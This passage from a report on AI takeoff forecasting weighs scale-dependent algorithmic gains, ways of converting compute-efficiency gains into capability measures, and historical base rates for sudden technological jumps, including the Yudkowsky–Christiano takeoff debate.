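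The opposite view has some theoretical support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts as for dense models, if one counts only the parameters in use. On this analysis, adding experts can shift the line without making it steeper. Forethought cites another study that estimated a 20x gain at just 10²⁰ FLOP. Because the estimates differ so widely, mixture-of-experts still has no agreed f(C), even though it is the most widely used architectural improvement since the Transformer.

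### Progress against one baseline and none against another

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. The company's algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap between the two models widens as compute grows. Their advantage over a dense Transformer stays at 2x every year, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

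Both measurements are correct. Matching this year's model with an LSTM would take more extra compute than matching last year's. But no one plans to train an LSTM, and the company has discovered nothing. For a takeoff forecast, the useful baseline is the method the leading developers already use, because only gains over that method can make their next model better on the same chips.

The problem is worse when the baseline is older. Forecasts start from historical estimates that cover about a decade, with the Transformer arriving in the middle. A steady yearly rate over that period could reflect a steady flow of discoveries, or a couple of discoveries combined with steady growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, the gains would continue only in the first case.

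### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson accepts the direction of this argument but thinks the effect is small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) begins with the case against his own view, using invented numbers throughout. Suppose mixture-of-experts is worth 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵. A company discovers it when the largest runs use 10²² FLOP, scales up a thousandfold, and records a 4x gain from better algorithms. With compute fixed at 10²², the gain would have stayed well below 4x, so using the 4x to estimate r, the returns to software research, gives too high an answer.

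Davidson replies that AI companies probably don't measure progress this way. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It looks up the 2026 model's performance on the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x.

That figure is still slightly too high, because the company used three times as much compute with the new methods. To correct it, the company trains another model with its 2026 methods, using only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the improvement remains at fixed compute, a gain of 2.5x.

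The bias is small because the baseline is only a year old. A new method gets undeserved credit only for the growth in compute since the last measurement, and Davidson thinks companies measure every few months. In this example, measuring yearly overstates the growth rate by about 30% (on a log scale, 3.3x is 1.3 times as much growth as 2.5x), but measuring every three months reduces the overstatement to less than 10% if the gains build up evenly over the year.

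The argument is sound, but outsiders can't see the numbers it is used to defend. Davidson is guessing at how companies arrive at the rumoured gains of 10x a year, and asks them to publish the data. The public estimates mostly compare models across several years, and the statistical ones assume that all improvements are parallel shifts. Even an error of a third could matter, because estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. For example, dividing an r of 1.2 by 1.3 gives about 0.9, and the predicted explosion would not last.

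### How a developer runs the check

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one company's procedure in detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token. Before training it, Reflection AI tested each proposed change to the method, data or numerical precision on a *scaling ladder*, a series of smaller models with from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters.

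The company first trains the current method at every size and fits a curve to the results:

L_base(C) = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the irreducible part of the loss. The company then trains models with the proposed change and uses the curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain at each size. Reflection AI found that random variation between runs can produce differences of up to 5%, so it ignores anything smaller. It adopts a change only if the gain appears reliably at different sizes and the change doesn't make training unstable or hurt the model's scores on other tests.

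A single multiplier doesn't show how the gain changes with size. If the gain is 1.2x at every size, the old and new methods have parallel curves. If it rises from 1.1x in the smallest run to 1.3x in the largest, the new method has a steeper curve, and its gain will probably be larger still in the final run. If it falls from 1.3x to 1.1x, it may be gone by the final run.

Every so often, Reflection AI bundles many proposals and trains the next-largest model with all of them. This shows whether the separate gains add up, which the MIT experiments suggest they often don't. If the bundle performs as predicted, it becomes the new baseline, so the company is always comparing new ideas with recent methods. This is close to the practice Davidson guessed at, but Reflection AI is only one company.

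Data repetition can also make results from small models misleading. Beam's final run repeated some of its best data several times. A small model needs less text, so it would see only fresh examples, which would make a scarce, high-quality dataset look better than it will be in the final run. The company therefore shrinks each dataset in proportion, so that small models repeat it about as often as Beam does. With these precautions, the ladder predicted Beam's loss correctly over four orders of magnitude of compute.

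The ladder still takes a lot of compute. Reflection AI found little useful signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Each model on the ladder gets the same number of training tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size. A 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 1/2,000 of the final run's compute, and a 6-billion-parameter model about 1/15. If the ladder used the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Beam, the smallest informative test took around 10²¹ FLOP, a thousand times more than the largest run in the MIT experiments. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run many tests of the ladder's smallest models but few of its largest.

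### Could small experiments have found the big ideas?

A scaling ladder is useful only if good ideas show some promise in small models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), which draws on the work with Sanderson and colleagues, reviews past innovations and divides them into compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models or even make them worse.

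| Innovation | What it changes | Estimated gain in training compute | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once | 20x to 50x | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | 7x to 11x | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8x to 7x | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | About 1x | Dependent |
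| Rotary encoding | Represents the positions of words | 1.7x | Independent |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the network's internal numbers stable | 1.67x | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of the chip's memory | About 1x, but 2x to 4x faster | Independent |

The large gains are all compute-dependent, and Josephson guesses that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative improvement. He concludes that the most important ideas needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder.

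The experiments behind the review give this only modest support. Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67x and sparse attention 0.52x, so both made training less efficient. In the larger model, the gains were 0.93x and 0.96x, so the harm nearly disappeared, but neither method became an improvement. The 0.96x is puzzling because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in that model, which should put its gain above 1 by the definition Sanderson and colleagues use. The combined gain from the three "independent" advances fell from 3.48x in the smaller model to 1.80x in the larger one, so these don't look very independent of scale either.

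A gain can grow with compute and still be obvious in a small test. The Transformer is the best example. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the original version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train as a translator and did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20x. A single modern AI chip could do the Transformer's training run in a few hours. Sanderson and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may often find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments first.

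The other big scale-dependent change supports Josephson's argument better. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong balance between model size and data partly because they had studied models that were too small, where the mistake made almost no difference. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

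Davidson had already objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though growing costs allowed fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that "small" experiments are now much larger than they used to be. One at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. The Beam ladder fits this description. Both positions imply that medium-sized experiments usually suffice. They differ over how many of these experiments a fixed stock of chips allows, and whether that is enough for a much faster pace of discovery.

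### Fixed compute can still be a lot of compute

Scale-dependent methods can still be valuable after compute stops growing, because their gain stays at the level that the existing chips allow. On the MIT extrapolation, if the Transformer had been invented only after compute had stopped growing at its 2023 level, it would still have made training hundreds of times as efficient. With compute fixed, however, the gains from old ideas would no longer grow automatically, so progress would come from new ideas alone. If the past is a guide, that progress would be uneven, with a few large improvements and many worth less than 2x.

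Forethought argues that scale dependence could make fast progress more likely. Each increase in compute makes some methods worthwhile that weren't before, and makes them easier to notice. Someone who discovered the Transformer today but implemented it badly might see only a 100x gain over an LSTM when 1,000x was possible, but they would still notice it. If AI research becomes fully automated when the largest runs use 10³² FLOP, there may be many methods left to find that nobody could have found at 10²⁷ FLOP.

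Epoch AI is more doubtful. It grants that undiscovered methods may do far more with the same compute, but asks why researchers haven't found them already. The obvious answer is that automated researchers might be better at finding them. No measurement can settle this, because the evidence from past training runs covers only methods that people found, at the scales they could afford.

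## Converting an efficiency gain into a capability gain

As in Amodei's illustrative scores, a method that makes training ten times as efficient doesn't make the next model ten times better. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold gain adds a similar amount of ability, which still has to be estimated.

Ability also has no natural unit, so "ten times as capable" has no meaning until the forecaster names a scale. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, a ratio of 1.7. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach with different units, the scores are 150 and 126, a ratio of 1.2. Ho and colleagues also have a formula for the length of task a model can complete, and by that formula GPT-5 can complete tasks 48 times as long as GPT-4 can.

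Converting an efficiency gain into a capability gain also works only for gains that reach the best models. This rules out distillation and methods that only make a finished model faster or cheaper to run.

### Human standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measures AI ability in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a profession. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates that once AI matches top human researchers, each further tenfold gain in effective compute would add about 1.2 SDs. The same gain would also allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. Tadepalli models these two benefits separately from capability. Greenblatt thinks that putting the whole gain into ability would add only 1.3 or 1.4 SDs.

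In a profession of two million people whose skill follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best person in the field. Greenblatt's figure is for AI near the top of the field, but the size of a gain is easier to picture for a median worker. A 2x gain, worth 0.36 SDs, would move that worker from 1,000,000th place to about 720,000th. A 10x gain would move them to about 230,000th, and a 100x gain to about 16,000th.

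The estimate is based mainly on exam scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, and Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 10x to 30x. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD higher than the model before it in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest. Each step probably took about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

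Greenblatt can also imagine the figure rising to 4 to 6 SDs, which would take AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, though he thinks this unlikely. He reasons from human brains, where one SD of size is about 12% of volume and goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A brain ten times as large would be about 20 SDs above average in size, and 20 × 0.3 gives 6 SDs of IQ. If a larger model also needs more training data, ten times the compute allows only about three times the size, which lowers the estimate to 3 SDs. Greenblatt expects AI's returns to size to move closer to the brain's as AI becomes superhuman.

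At 5 SDs per tenfold gain, even a 2x improvement would add 1.5 SDs, more than a 10x improvement adds under the main estimate. But the argument extrapolates from a modest correlation among ordinary brains to a brain far outside human variation. Greenblatt also notes that aging and harmful mutations could shrink brains and separately lower IQ, which would make size look more useful than it is. The exam results are better evidence for the near future because they at least come from language models.

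### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparisons with people become hard to check once AI passes the best of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models only with one another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from benchmark results, without using release dates or training compute.

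Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless, but differences can be compared, because in theory a ten-point gain is an equally large improvement anywhere on the scale.

The same ten-point gain can look much larger on one test than on another, so someone can make an advance look more dramatic by choosing which test to quote. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index. According to Epoch AI, a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

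### A worked illustration

How many points is a tenfold gain worth? Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The other inputs have to be assumptions. Purely as an illustration, let training compute grow 4x a year and software efficiency 10x a year. Effective compute then grows 40x a year, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, and

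14 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 9 points for each tenfold gain

A 10x gain is then worth about 9 points, or seven and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A 100x gain is worth about 17 points, or 15 months, and a 2x gain less than 3 points. (At the same software rate, a 10x gain equals a full year of *software* progress. It equals fewer months here because growing compute also pushes the index up.)

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. At the illustration's rate, that 5-point increase corresponds to 3.7x as much effective compute. A 10x gain would raise the score by almost twice as much, and a 2x gain by about half as much.

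A 2x gain would also be hard to detect. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, three points below Epoch AI's later figure. Revising the index can therefore move a score by more than a 2x gain would. Even the record score of 174 was at the top edge of the 90% range that Epoch AI had projected from the existing trend for early November.

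Now suppose software efficiency improves by only 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. Dividing the same 14 points by 1.08 makes each tenfold gain worth 13 points, or 11 months of progress. The slower software has been improving, the more each tenfold gain must have been worth, because the same progress came from less growth in effective compute. A sceptic who cites 3x a year to show that a sudden 10x gain would be extraordinary must also accept that it would matter more.

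| Basis for the conversion | 2x gain | 10x gain | 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index up 14 points a year, compute 4x, software 10x | 2.6 points | 8.7 points | 17 points |
| Index up 14 points a year, compute 4x, software 3x | 3.9 points | 13 points | 26 points |
| Index up 6 points a year, compute 4x, software 10x | 1.1 points | 3.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Slope measured on Llama models | 2.8 points | 9.2 points | 18 points |

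The third row uses the pace of models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If effective compute was growing just as fast then, a tenfold gain was worth less than half as much as it is now, but effective compute may have been growing more slowly. Either way, the pace of 14 points a year comes from a period when developers introduced a major new method, and the next period may be different.

The last row takes the benefit of extra compute that Ho and colleagues estimated from three Llama families and converts it to index points. It doesn't rely on any trend over time. The average gain is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the families range from 7 to 11. This is a useful check on the illustration, although the models are now old and mostly small.

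GPT-4.5 shows that such a gain can underwhelm people. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) calls it perhaps the only model at the time with solidly ten times more effective compute. The paper also raises the possibility that the returns looked "somewhat disappointing" only because the increase was too small and OpenAI hadn't given the model good reinforcement learning. On the index, GPT-4.5 scores 138, about 8 points more than the last version of GPT-4o, which is roughly what the illustration predicts for a tenfold gain.

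### The length of task a model can complete

Index points mean little to most people, so forecasters often use task length instead. This is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with METR's measurements and found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Their formula, combined with the Llama slope, implies that a 10x efficiency gain lets a model complete tasks about 4.2 times as long. Under Epoch AI's rougher rule, 5 index points corresponded to one doubling of task length when the index launched, so the illustration's 9 points would make tasks 3.4 times as long.

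A model that could handle one-hour tasks would thus be able to handle tasks of three or four hours. A 2x efficiency gain would lengthen the tasks a model can handle by about half, and a 100x gain would multiply their length by 11 to 17. These are the largest results from any of the conversions, and they are still much smaller than the efficiency gains behind them.

The conversion assumes that the relationship still holds for longer tasks and that test tasks resemble real work. There is reason to doubt the second assumption. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

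### Gains that don't multiply

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, objects to multiplying the gains of successive years. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after, it doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit.

Cheaper computing compounds because every later model benefits from it, but Nesov thinks much algorithmic progress is useful for only a few years. A better way of selecting training text can stop helping once larger models need more text, and post-training aimed at this year's benchmarks adds little when developers move on to others. As evidence, Nesov cites an experiment that trained the original Transformer and a modernised version on the same data. After six years of improvements, the modern version was about 5x as efficient, or 1.3x a year. The experiment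 left out mixture-of-experts, so the full gain is larger.

In the same discussion, another forecaster replied that most of the big improvements have kept working as models grew, including the Transformer, Chinchilla's training recipe and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. The forecaster also cited published comparisons in which efficiency rose by about 4x a year for a year or more.

Nesov's objection matters little for a claim about one 10x gain on one test, but it is much more serious for a forecast that multiplies three 10x gains and predicts what a 1,000x gain would make possible. Such a forecast needs evidence that all three gains help with the same task. A single index can hide this problem because it averages over skills that improve at different rates. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering. At the illustration's rate, those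 6 points represent a nearly fivefold difference in effective compute. The software engineering score is probably more relevant to a forecast about automated AI research.

### Progress that shows up only at the frontier

The usual measures of efficiency may also understate software progress. A critic of *AI 2027* doubted that developers would keep cutting the compute needed to match Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, by 3.5x a year. The *AI 2027* team answered that much of software progress improves performance at the same or a larger compute budget. If so, measuring how little compute someone needs to reproduce an old model would miss a lot of that progress.

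This is plausible, since developers put most of their effort into better models and have little reason to rebuild a 2022 model with as little compute as possible. But distillation biases the same measures the other way. Better performance at the frontier is also harder to attribute, because it usually comes from software and extra compute together.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate them. They estimated that with training compute held fixed, better software would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, a little over half the total rise at the frontier. That is about 7 index points a year, with a range of roughly 2 to 12. A forecaster who accepts the *AI 2027* team's reply should use an estimate like this one instead of converting from an efficiency gain. The range is wide, though, and depends on the same three Llama families.

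### Abilities with no compute equivalent

If an old method levels off below the new one's performance, no amount of extra compute will make it match. The new method could then be extremely important even though no efficiency figure can be calculated for it.

Reasoning models are the closest real example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and extends the curve until it reaches o1's score. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and ranged from 1x to 100x across several benchmarks and pairs of models.

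The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI found little benefit for personal writing. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from letting the model think longer before answering, which takes more compute every time someone uses it. Epoch AI also warns that a very large pre-training equivalent can be "purely fictional", because not enough text exists for a run that size.

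On the capabilities index, o1 scored 13 points above GPT-4o with probably less than 20% more training compute. That would be a 33x gain under the illustration's conversion, but about 10x under the one in the table's second row, which uses 13 points per tenfold gain. So the conversion is least precise for the kind of sudden gain being forecast.

Using more computing power to run a model doesn't always close such a gap either. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes however much text it was allowed to write, while GPT-5 got past two hours. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much cheaper GPT-5 is than GPT-4o for a two-hour task.

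### When to trust the conversion

Predictions about small efficiency gains are fairly reliable for familiar tasks. If a developer measures a 2x efficiency gain on coding benchmarks and it holds at full scale, the next model will probably do somewhat better on similar coding tasks. The improvement in the table is one to four index points, and an error within that range won't change anyone's view of takeoff.

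The choice of conversion matters much more for large extrapolations. Greenblatt describes the same progress in two ways, with each tenfold gain either adding 1.2 SDs or improving the model's rank within a profession by a factor of 20. The two versions roughly agree for someone moderately above average. But after a millionfold gain, a model that began as good as the tenth-best person in a field of two million would match the best of about 13 trillion people on the ranking version and the best of more than 10²⁷ on the SD version. Greenblatt expects the SD version to be too fast near the top of the human range and the ranking version to be too slow beyond it, but no data can yet show where the actual rate falls between them.

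For a new ability, the forecaster has to argue from what the method does, because the curve was fitted to models that lacked the ability. Greenblatt offers a partial alternative for AI that is already close to human researchers. Forecasters could measure how long AI took to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best, adjust for any acceleration, and express further progress in units of that gap. This doesn't rely on effective compute, but it can't be done until AI has crossed the gap.

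## Judging how likely a single large jump is

A sudden 10x or 100x gain could come from a single discovery or from many ordinary improvements in quick succession. The second route would require much faster research. The first wouldn't, but discoveries that large have been rare in the history of technology.

### Building a base rate

To estimate how rarely large jumps happen, a forecaster has to define a jump, list the cases that might qualify, and count the occasions when a jump could have happened but didn't. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the research group kept expanding until 2020, measures a jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took five,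 so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years ahead, and "robust" if the new result clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the same study, that these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress. Jumps can be this rare and still account for that much progress because some of the trends include many centuries in which little happened.

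These rates may be too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for suspected jumps. One forecaster avoided that problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The forecaster judged that 12 had made a big jump, guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and got a similar rate of 0.1% a year.

These rates are hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years of progress. If efficiency ordinarily improves 3x a year, a ten-year jump would be a gain of about 59,000x, and a 100x gain would equal only 4.2 years of progress. A jump of a few years would be enough to matter for a takeoff forecast, so the study's finding of no jump in either of its two AI trends is less reassuring than it sounds. Grace describes AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, as "only a few years ahead" of its trend, which had just two years of data behind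 it. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one 2008 result, four years ahead of the trend, stands out.

### What past jumps looked like

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | How sudden it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 | Sudden |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Sudden, but a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words |
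| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets had been getting faster but could not yet fly that far |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft had been improving for 16 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 | A related material had appeared a year earlier |
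| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | Under 10 | Sudden, but small by this measure |

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft then got steadily faster, but none could cross the ocean without landing until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as liners. Anyone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

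The likelihood of a jump depends as much on the measure as on the invention. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT for their weight, but Grace found no clear evidence that they cost less for the same explosive power. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This suggests that AI is much more likely to jump on one benchmark than in overall usefulness.

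The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially at a constant rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate was already rising, as the data suggest. AI forecasters face the same problem whenever progress has recently sped up.

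### The Transformer and reasoning models

Ho and colleagues compared 103 Transformers with 127 other language models, most of them older designs such as the LSTM. They estimated that the Transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%. In their model, loss falls so slowly with compute that matching this small improvement without the Transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times.

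At their rate of 2.7x a year, 7.2x equals two years of algorithmic progress. But training compute was also growing about fourfold a year, so effective compute was growing about 11x a year. At that rate, the Transformer was worth only ten months of overall progress, and the top of the interval is worth 19 months. A forecaster who says that a discovery was "worth two years" has to specify whether that means algorithmic or overall progress. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because if the fit understates how much scale helps, a 4.6% fall in loss is worth less than 7.2x.

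Part of the gain came immediately, since the original Transformer already saved more than 20x in compute on translation. The rest probably came later, as larger training runs increased its advantage over LSTMs to the roughly 350x that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for 2023. Ho and colleagues found almost no increase with scale, with a gain of 6.6x at 10²² FLOP and 7.2x at 10²⁵. However, they assumed that the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale, so their equation could hardly have shown a large change. Nobody could have used a 350x gain in 2017, because nobody was training language models at the scale of 2023.

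Reasoning models are the other candidate for a large jump. OpenAI's o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o and scored 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 26 months, so o1 was about 19 months ahead of the old trend. At the pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, it was only four months ahead. The old trend is the right one for judging how surprising o1 was at the time, but the new one is better for judging whether the next model is a surprise.

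Progress in reasoning was also partly sudden and partly gradual. OpenAI released a weaker preview of o1 about three months before the full version, then kept improving the method by using far more reinforcement learning. This continued fast progress fits a pattern in the older technologies. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that the first jump may matter less than the faster progress that follows.

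Single discoveries worth 2x are therefore common, and Amodei says that companies occasionally find one worth 10x. The Transformer and reasoning were each worth 10x when they appeared, give or take a factor of three. There is no example of a language-model discovery that was worth 100x when it appeared.

### Thresholds and human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, doubts that we can learn much about AI from such records. In 2021 he debated the question with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. Scott Alexander summarised their arguments in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

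Yudkowsky argues that a technology can improve in small steps while its effects change abruptly. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each split causes 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. Physicists had an almost-working reactor an hour before they had a working one, but the almost-working one produced far less power.

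The other main example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed fairly little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Natural selection favored people who were good at making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be able to build spaceships, which had never been selected for. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, and that AI researchers might find such a change too.

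Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for good engineers. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI companies badly want useful systems and would adopt such an improvement as soon as it helped at all, probably while their systems were still weak. More generally, a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make, so if many people want the invention, somebody will make the worse version first.

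On this view, jumps happen mostly where few people have been trying. Christiano thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, succeeded because a large laboratory took up a problem that individual programmers or small teams had worked on before. Even so, he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress. A newcomer has much less room to make a similar jump in an industry that already spends enormous sums on AI.

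AI Impacts' data give some support to the idea that progress is smoother in crowded fields, because jumps were more common in side features than in measures of what people mainly wanted. But Grace lists the effect of direct effort as an open question, so the study doesn't establish the idea.

Yudkowsky accepts that deliberate effort could change the shape of progress, but sees no reason why it must make progress smooth. Evolution produced general intelligence without selecting for it. He also has less faith than Christiano in an industry's ability to notice valuable ideas. And a line that looks smooth in hindsight may not have helped anyone at the time. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

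That example is a good argument that AI could have sudden effects, but the AI in it improves at the same rate every year, so it is not evidence that one algorithm will bring a 100x gain. The evolution example is relevant to that claim, though it is a single case with a disputed explanation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees with Christiano that it deserves little weight. It also reports that Christiano, the gradualist of the two, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

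### An undiscovered kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes gives a more specific reason to expect a jump. He argues that language models will never become superintelligent, however far developers scale them, but that a different, fairly simple learning algorithm will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and its outer layer, the cortex, has much the same structure throughout. Yet humans learned to farm, do science and run companies with this one design, which didn't have to be changed for each task.

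Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the algorithm could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that developers spent on language models in 2022. He also thinks that the new kind of AI would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. He says that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions that, by his estimate, *AI 2027* assumes.

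A thousandfold saving equals three years of progress at 10x a year, or more than six years at 3x a year. The jump would be even larger than that, because the new AI would also be far more capable than the models of 2022.

Byrnes thinks a simple algorithm for intelligence could take a great deal of work to find but look elegant in hindsight, as many mathematical proofs do. This is part of his answer to the objection that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is so much money to be made, but gives Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as examples of ones that happened. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

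AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The group says it would change its mind if intelligence proved unusually simple even for an invention and very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

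Even a discovery that overturns what experts believed can have almost no practical effect. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. One of its results is a faster algorithm for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes must grow roughly with the cube of the number of points, n³. The new algorithm lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring any extra overhead, that saves 0.7% of the work for a network of a million points, and the network would need about 10⁶⁰² points to halve the work. For someone forecasting takeoff, AI's success at finding surprising algorithms therefore isn't yet evidence of large practical gains.

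### Why large computers might get there first

Greenblatt's main objection to Byrnes is that before anyone has an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on one gaming graphics card, someone will probably have a version that is a thousand times less efficient. A company with a data center a thousand times as powerful as that card could already use this version. Greenblatt therefore expects such a company to automate much of AI research more than a year before a superintelligence could be trained on one card. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would make the transition even more gradual.

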